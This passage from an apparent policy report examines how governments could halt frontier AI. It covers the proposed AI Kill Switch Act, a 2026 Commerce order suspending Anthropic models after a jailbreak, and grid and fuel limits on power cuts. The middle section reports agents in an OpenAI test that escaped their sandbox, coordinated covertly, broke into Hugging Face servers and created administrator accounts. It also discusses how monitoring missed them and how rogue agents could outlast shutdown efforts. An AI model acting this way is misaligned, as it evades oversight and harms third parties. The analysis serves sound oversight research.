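A national pause faces legal difficulties beyond speed. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that authority for lasting limits on AI must come from Congress, and that some limits would conflict with the First Amendment, which they think probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Secrecy rules for AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, which courts very rarely accept. Mark and Scher would also treat restrictions on releasing a model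 openly, or on offering online access to it, as prior restraints. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, so he reached these conclusions despite wanting the limits to work. They suggest that stopping the chips would be on firmer legal ground than banning research that gets more out of each chip, although the draft treaty depends on both.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

A bill in Congress would fill part of the gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on July 23, 2026. It would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, order a company to shut down a model.

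The bill covers a company only if it operates a covered AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The secretary must revisit the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so they could widen without a new law.

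Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The government may include graduated responses in its rules, starting with slower service or the loss of one dangerous capability. A company might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model, so that a hospital, for example, would not lose its software altogether.

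An order requires a "covered incident". The bill has four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Control is lost, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

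The order can go out once the secretary has consulted the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and found that such an incident has occurred. It must be proportionate to the incident. The company has to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government must then verify compliance itself, by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. This check would help Washington enforce its own order, but it would do little to reassure a treaty partner, because on-site inspection is optional and no clause provides for sharing the findings with another country.

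A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Under existing law, by contrast, the government may have to wait for a judge before anything stops.

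Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a company that only just met the revenue condition, 25 days of fines at that rate would equal a year's revenue from the system. A much larger company might find the fine bearable. The secretary can impose it only after notice and a chance for a hearing. In a fast-moving emergency, the threat of a lawsuit by the attorney general, which the bill also allows, might be more effective.

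### What the bill would miss

The bill requires that an incident has already occurred, which limits a government that wants to act on a warning. But only one of the four kinds of incident requires deaths or damage. A model that hid a single action from its monitor would meet the definition, so the secretary could often act before anyone came to harm. Some people will see this as the bill's main danger, since today's models might trigger such a clause fairly often and an administration could then choose which company to punish. The bill's proportionality requirement is the chief protection against that.

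The exclusion for testing is a clearer flaw. Nothing that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" counts as an incident. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to the July episode in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But those models escaped during an internal evaluation, and Tom's Hardware points out that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new power. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a model inside another company's servers is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so the argument could go either way. Congress could add a sentence to the bill to settle the question before an emergency.

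The secretary might also hear about an incident too late, because companies would have 15 days to report it. By contrast, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader discussion draft that six House members released in June 2026, would give developers 24 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* notes that the government's main body for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sits in the Commerce Department and has no authority to restrict them. The Kill Switch Act would give the shutdown power to a different department, which would have to acquire the expertise.

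The bill would not solve the Brown example either. The mid-sized firm running the rogue agent probably earns less than $500 million from it, and doesn't sell access to it if the firm is the only user. The bill may well cover the original developer, but that company has no control over the agent. The bill does not cover the building's owner or the utility. A large laboratory that kept its most powerful model for its own researchers would also fail to meet at least one condition for coverage, offering the system to others, and the models that most worry governments may be the ones that developers have not released. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

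The bill is even weaker as the basis for a pause. Each order applies to one company and responds to one incident. The abilities that companies must maintain concern finished systems, not training runs, so a company that trained a larger model internally while its public service was suspended might not break the order. The secretary also could not extend an order to competitors whose systems had not caused an incident. An order has no fixed end date, so it could keep one model offline for months, but the company would have a stronger case that the order had become disproportionate as the danger receded. A national pause would need a different law that covered training, applied to every developer above some threshold and could be used before an accident.

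Even the emergency power is still a proposal. If Congress does not pass Lieu and Moran's bill before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and they would have to introduce it again.

### Other bills, and the powers of Europe and China

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would place large AI developers under federal supervision, but none of the powers Mollenkamp describes would let an official order a model offline. Mollenkamp reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire federally licensed auditors to check them twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, though state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. That would make it harder for a state such as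 California to write a shutdown power over training before Congress did. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the preemption a "generational mistake".

Anthropic's own proposal would let the government block a model, but only through a judge. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, and The Next Web reported that the government would first have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The Kill Switch Act lets the government act first and leaves the company to appeal. In a crisis that unfolds over hours, Anthropic's approach would bring back most of the delay that the Brown paper describes. There is still a serious argument for it, because Anthropic has reason to fear an official who can switch off its products without first convincing a judge. In February 2026, as Rozenshtein recounts, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth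 threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A possible compromise, which neither bill adopts, is an order that takes effect at once but expires within a few days unless a judge extends it.

The European Union already has a power that Congress is still debating. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers only the European market, so an American company could comply by withdrawing from Europe while continuing to run and train the same model at home. The act also generally exempts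 research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it would be a weak basis for a pause on training, even in Europe.

China's published rules are similar, but the state that enforces them is stronger. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, regulators can order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. The measures do not apply to developers that offer nothing to the Chinese public. China's Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. This power comes close to forced disconnection, for which American law has no well-tested tool. The Chinese state also owns the main grid companies and telecommunications carriers, so an order would probably meet fewer legal obstacles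 than in the United States. A foreign government would find it harder to confirm compliance, because it could not rely on an open lawsuit or a hostile press to expose a failure.

### An off switch as a target

Opponents of the Kill Switch Act object that a mandatory off switch could itself do harm. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) accuses the sponsors of basing policy on science fiction. One practical objection is that if a bank, a hospital and an airline all depend on the same model, an attacker who steals the means of shutting it down can disrupt all of them at once. An enemy government might value that ability more than any secret the model contains.

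The bill's defenders can answer that each company would keep its own controls and the government would send its order to people who would then use them, so there would be no central shutdown control. Companies can already take their hosted models offline, and attackers can already target that ability. The bill would require companies to maintain it and perhaps improve it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, compares it to brakes, which let people drive faster. An attack on shutdown controls would be much more worrying with governed chips, because an attacker with one stolen signing key might be able to disable hardware in many companies' data centers.

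This answer is mostly right, but the quality of the controls depends on rules that nobody has written. The text does not require companies to protect a shutdown mechanism from intruders or to keep it on equipment the model cannot reach. If the mechanism runs on the same network as the model, a rogue model could disable it. If using it takes so many approvals that no intruder could misuse it, the company may be slow to use it in an emergency.

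## Two cases from summer 2026: a government order and an escaped agent

Two events in summer 2026 showed what happened when someone had to stop a frontier model. In June, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. In July, AI agents left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

### June 12, hour by hour

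On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials on Thursday, June 11, and told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it the same day.

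The events of Friday, June 12, in Eastern time, come mostly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026):

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them.
- At 1 p.m. the government phoned to give the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at Anthropic says the caller mentioned a "national security threat" and gave no details.
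- At 5:21 p.m., by Anthropic's account, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

Anthropic let the 90-minute ultimatum pass, and the letter came almost three hours later. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. The company obeyed the binding order less than five hours after it arrived. A firm that refuses a request by phone may still obey a legal document, which is a good reason to settle the legal authority before a crisis.

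### A letter about exports

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, uses these letters to privately notify a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The letter required Anthropic to get a license "until further notice" before exporting Mythos or Fable anywhere or transferring them to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

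Lutnick cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert said the department had never used this power before, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. The second lets the bureau require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

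This route was fast because it has few steps. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). That speed also left the order's legal basis weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

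These doubts made little practical difference in June, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. The lawsuit that Mayer Brown describes came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada and filed on June 23, a week before the controls ended. A company that fought the order could have made it much less effective.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The order therefore applied to foreigners living in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as customers abroad.

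According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Whether or not officials intended a worldwide shutoff, Anthropic could obey the order that evening only by imposing one. Exemptions in a narrower halt will work only if operators can already tell exempt users from the rest.

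Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Businesses whose software automatically called Fable also faced interruptions. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to check their sales systems and coding tools for such connections (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

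The withdrawal did limited harm because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and Fable had been public for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would do more harm. Allies were still angry. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and French politicians urged Europeans to back domestic companies that Washington could not switch off.

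### The disputed reason

Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence users, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. The company understood from conversations that the real reason for the order was the jailbreak. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, by comparison, officials would first have to find that a defined incident had occurred.

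The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) soon offered a rival explanation, reporting that the controls followed suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the White House had raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

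Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing dangerous through the jailbreak. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

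Administration officials replied that Mythos was more dangerous than any rival model, so a flaw in its safeguards mattered more. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. A tester at the UK AI Security Institute had also announced "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's example gave an attacker very little help, but they cannot rule out a worse bypass. Officials had a few hours to decide and no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was.

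*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic was already suing the government over a Pentagon blacklisting, and that the order did not cover OpenAI, although OpenAI's models had shown comparable abilities. The administration denied any connection with the earlier dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth undermined that denial by presenting the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. An emergency power that looks like a weapon against a critic will be harder to use the next time, even for a good reason.

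### The terms of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, but on June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos. About 100 organizations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), but Fable remained offline.

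On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model. According to Frenkel and Swanson, his letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, and to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying publicly that his department had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had in practice needed federal approval, though no statute requires it for AI models.

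Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to warn quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide computing capacity for government tests. Fable returned on July 1.

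The 18 days ended through negotiations over a fix that the government could test itself. A pause in AI development would have no such natural end point, because no patch would show that training could safely resume.

### What the order left running

Lutnick's letter controlled who could receive the models. It did not ban training, and Anthropic kept the weights and its chips. The order may have slowed research by keeping foreign employees away from the newest models, but did not stop it. The company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports.

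Commerce also didn't need inspectors to verify the shutoff, because customers noticed at once that Fable was gone. Continued use within the government was much less visible. Anthropic announced that it was removing access for all users, but The Irish Times reported on June 15 that, according to American officials and company executives, the Pentagon and other agencies were still using its most advanced models. A foreign government watching from outside could have confirmed only that the public service was down, which would not be enough for a treaty between rivals.

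The administration soon obtained a milder restriction without an order. In late June OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's experience probably made the request harder for OpenAI to refuse. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) mentions both the request and the end of the Anthropic controls. But limiting which customers get a model does not restrict what the developer does with it in its own laboratory, and a version of GPT-5.6 took part in the next case.

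### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to have no open internet connection, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck found ways to leave each other messages, reach the internet and search for the answers elsewhere. They guessed that Hugging Face might have some of them.

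Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

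OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's own accounts, except July 13, which comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
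| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face had discovered an intruder | It cut off the agents' access |
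| July 17 | OpenAI had read Hugging Face's public disclosure | It asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its own data |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flagged odd account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI found credentials that matched Hugging Face's investigation | It told Hugging Face, and went public the next day |

The agents regained internet access on July 8, so they operated outside the sandbox for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The alert came nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

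### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew it had caused it. Its automated monitoring, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, detected the attack. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. The safeguards on commercial models blocked this work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines. A government that switched off every AI service during such an attack would deprive defenders of this help.

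Hugging Face could expel the agents but not shut them down. By July 16, when it published its disclosure, it had reported the attack to the police but did not know which model was behind it. Until July 20, even a government with full legal authority would not have known whom to order to stop. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, and on July 19 they gained full control of a cluster of research computers there.

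OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, because they were running on its research infrastructure in a test its staff had started. Staff stopped the active runs shortly after they began investigating the July 19 alert, without needing a court order or a power cut. The failure was in detection, the first rung on the ladder of responses drawn up by Colgan and colleagues.

Cleanup took longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and they found that agents running on a different model had reused material left by earlier ones. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on July 29 they found and stopped one more version. If a company searching its own computers overlooked a running copy for six days, outside inspectors would struggle to confirm that a particular model was off everywhere.

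### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI changed its procedures after the incident. Its main detection tool is now chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions. The company had such monitors before July, but they did not cover this test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they now cover all testing and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behavior) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

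OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alerts, responders then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the whole process could take an hour. That would probably have been fast enough in July, when, by OpenAI's timeline, the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from their first theft of secrets on Hugging Face's servers to running their own commands there. Faster agents would leave less time to respond, and OpenAI eventually wants to shut down the most serious cases without human involvement. It is also building tools to halt a whole category of tests across the company and to end a test if nobody answers the alert.

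The rule about doubt matters more than the time limit. On June 27 an alert worked, but the people who investigated it let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which should help when a junior employee has to interrupt an expensive experiment at night.

OpenAI calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it probably makes the monitoring look better than it is, because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying the incident. An agent that misbehaved in an unfamiliar way might not trigger an alert.

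OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, at what the company called significant cost. The pause halted some frontier training, which the Commerce Department's order had not done, but OpenAI chose its scope and could end it at any time.

Outsiders checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They represented METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk. OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their assignment excluded the June alert and everything OpenAI did to shut the models down, so the public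 evidence that the research model is off comes mostly from OpenAI.

### How far two cases can be stretched

Both companies are American, controlled the models they had to stop, and wanted to be seen cooperating. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long fight with the government could have scared investors. A company with less to lose, or one whose government wanted it to continue, might behave differently. Neither case involved a model whose weights were already public, and developers cannot withdraw weights once they are public.

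The July incident was also an easy test of an off switch. OpenAI believes the agents were fixated on finding test answers, and nothing in its accounts suggests that they tried to prevent their own shutdown. An agent trying to survive might have hidden its activity better or moved to computers that OpenAI did not control.

The sample is also skewed because outsiders hear about an escape only when someone detects and discloses it. Undetected escapes are missing, and escapes that were stopped without publicity may be too. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described a separate incident the day before it admitted its role at Hugging Face. A pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and OpenAI paused the model.

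## Cutting the power: evidence from electricity grids

OpenAI and Anthropic both controlled the machines on which their models ran, so neither case required anyone to interfere with the electricity supply. If a developer and its data center operator could not or would not act, a government might try to cut the power, which is the last step in the sequence that Colgan and colleagues describe. No government has publicly tried this against an AI system. But since 2024, power line faults in northern Virginia have several times caused large numbers of data centers to disconnect from the grid at once. Their backup systems are meant to keep the computers running when that happens.

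### From the substation to the chips

A large data center usually draws electricity from a high-voltage line through a substation, which lowers the voltage. Inside the building, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that takes over when the grid voltage sags. Diesel generators back up the batteries. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

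Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes the changeover in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A switch disconnects the grid in a fraction of a cycle (a full cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds), the batteries pick up the load, and a signal starts the generators. The computers carry on without losing a transaction. At a site with full backup, the typical sequence looks like this:

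| Time since the grid cut | Source of power | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Batteries | Running |
| Ten seconds to a few minutes | Generators start and take over from the batteries | Running |
| Hours | Generators, on fuel stored at the site | Running |
| Days | Generators, with fuel deliveries | Running while deliveries continue |
| After the tanks are empty | None, once the batteries drain | Off |

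Some sites lack full backup power. A service with millions of users has to keep running, but a training run saves its progress at intervals and can resume from the last saved copy, so its operator may decide that generators cost too much. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had left out both generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs at its Atlanta AI site because the local grid was reliable enough. A grid cut would stop such chips immediately. Power cuts may therefore work better for pausing training than for an emergency stop, which usually has to shut down models already in service.

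### What happened in northern Virginia

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection worked each time, but about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data center load moved to backup power. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government research center, reports that dozens of facilities disconnected because their protection systems treated the brief drop in voltage as an outage.

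The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, reviewed the event. According to Power Magazine, NERC found that the data centers' own settings, not utility equipment, had disconnected the load. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip in voltage. Many sites count disturbances, and after three in a minute they stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. Most of the lost load stayed off the grid for hours.

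A similar event on February 17, 2025, also took about 1,500 MW of load off the grid. The largest so far began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when part of a 230-kilovolt line pulled loose from its fitting. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the sequence for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. Within 24 seconds, 2,970 MW of data center load had left the grid. This loss raised the voltage on the remaining network, and 67 seconds later another 1,099 MW left. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4% of the demand on its system. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

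Colgan and colleagues likewise cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. All this is good evidence about the first few hours, but there is less evidence about the following days. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* describes a fire that disabled a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in summer 2025. Citing the state's environment agency, it reports that the data centers served by the substation used backup power for several days. However, nobody was trying to keep those data centers off, and fuel trucks could presumably reach them.

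### How long the diesel lasts

A site that draws 100 MW, including its cooling, uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours each hour. A large generator gets roughly 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a gallon of diesel, so running the site on generators burns about 6,700 gallons (25,000 liters) an hour. If its tanks hold enough for 48 hours, a fairly common amount, they hold about 320,000 gallons. A road tanker carrying 8,000 gallons keeps the site going for another 72 minutes, so it needs 20 deliveries a day to run indefinitely.

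If police turned the tankers back at the gate, the site would run out of power two days after the grid connection was cut. To shut the site down, the government would therefore have to stop the fuel as well as cut the grid power. Stopping the fuel should not be physically difficult, since 20 tankers a day are hard to hide, but it would require a second order, addressed to the fuel suppliers or the site's owner.

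The operator could also make the fuel last by switching off most of the machines. Using Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, full tanks at this site would last as follows:

| Load kept running | H100s it can support | Fuel per hour | Time until the tanks are empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 77,000 | 6,700 gallons | 2 days |
| 25 MW | 19,000 | 1,700 gallons | 8 days |
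| 1.3 MW | 1,000 | 90 gallons | 5 months |

The last row slightly overstates how long backup power would last, because generators burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour at low output and backup engines break down if they run for months. Still, a rogue agent that needed only a few hundred chips could outlast a blockade by weeks if people at the site helped it, knowingly or not.

At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, 77,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about nine hours. An operator determined to break the treaty could therefore complete five such runs in the two days after the grid is cut. A power cut can enforce a months-long pause, but it cannot stop a run that is nearly finished.

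### Orders that start generators

The emergency orders that let PJM take data centers off the grid in 2026 relied on the data centers being able to keep running on backup generation. The Energy Department issued the first order on June 30 and extended it before the July 4 holiday. It let PJM call on backup generation at "major facilities", including data centers, as a last resort before declaring an energy emergency alert (Kenney, 2026, *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups*). The purpose was to free electricity for homes and their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

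At least one Virginia data center burned diesel during that heat wave, as EconDash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* reports. Data centers can also volunteer for demand response, in which customers agree to take less from the grid when supply is tight, but they make up only about 5% of the customers enrolled with PJM.

A second order followed on October 12, ahead of another period of high demand. It ran from Tuesday to Friday of that week and again let PJM direct backup generation as a last resort, according to Raw Story's *Alarm as Trump admin invokes emergency powers 'to mitigate blackout risks'* (2026).

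To stop a rogue AI, officials would also have to forbid the use of generators, which neither order did. The orders still have some value as rehearsals. They establish a line of communication from the Energy Department through the grid operator to the data centers, and they show that officials can list exempt services in advance. The July list included first responders, air traffic control, water treatment and natural gas facilities.

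PJM also proposed a standing arrangement that would let new data centers connect without bringing new power plants if they agreed to be the first customers cut off in a shortage (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision left the issue largely with the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

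In March, FERC had also denied a request to declare that PJM could refuse large customers it could not reliably serve, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). Without new legislation, a regional operator is unlikely to obtain powers like these to stop an AI system if it cannot easily obtain them to prevent blackouts, which is its normal purpose.

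Contracts could also settle in advance whether the grid may interrupt a data center's power in a shortage. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes a "non-firm" service that connects a data center sooner if it accepts interruptions until the grid can fully support it. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that several other grid operators proposed flexible arrangements for large customers in November. But a company that expects interruptions has a strong reason to install more generators and batteries, so these contracts could make a later halt harder.

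Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers that draw 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have whatever equipment their utility needs to curtail them when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, orders emergency blackouts. Earlier in an emergency, ERCOT can tell large sites with backup generation either to use it or to reduce their demand. The curtailment equipment is the nearest thing in American law to a grid switch for data centers, and a government could use it in a halt. However, the legal trigger is a shortage of electricity, and a site that switches to its own generators has complied. The Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth* draws lessons from Texas and Virginia about the limits of existing grid rules, which legislators wrote before single customers needed a gigawatt.

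### Sites with their own power plants

Some new campuses will hardly depend on the grid. Developers who do not want to wait years for a grid connection are building gas turbines or fuel cells next to their data centers. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. At the rate used above, that capacity could run roughly 8 million H100s. Cutting power at the utility's substation would have little or no effect on these sites.

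Off-grid data centers still need fuel. Gas usually arrives by pipeline, and a site cannot store much of it, so closing one valve could stop the turbines sooner than a blockade would empty a diesel tank. The pipeline company would have to cooperate, and the valve could not also serve homes. The site would then probably switch to diesel generators, as a small off-grid data center in Virginia did when its gas turbines went down for 24 hours in July 2026. A government would therefore have to block the gas and the diesel together. A campus with its own nuclear reactor would be even harder to stop, because reactors can run for a year or more between refuelings.

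Governments have more control before a plant is built than after. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline that would have supplied fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5-gigawatt Oracle campus. Axios reports that the decision could contribute to a delay of years. A state that wants to be able to cut power later could require a shutoff valve or a limit on stored fuel as a condition of its permits. It would have to do so now, because it may want to stop sites in 2028 that receive their permits this year.

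### Dropping gigawatts without damaging the grid

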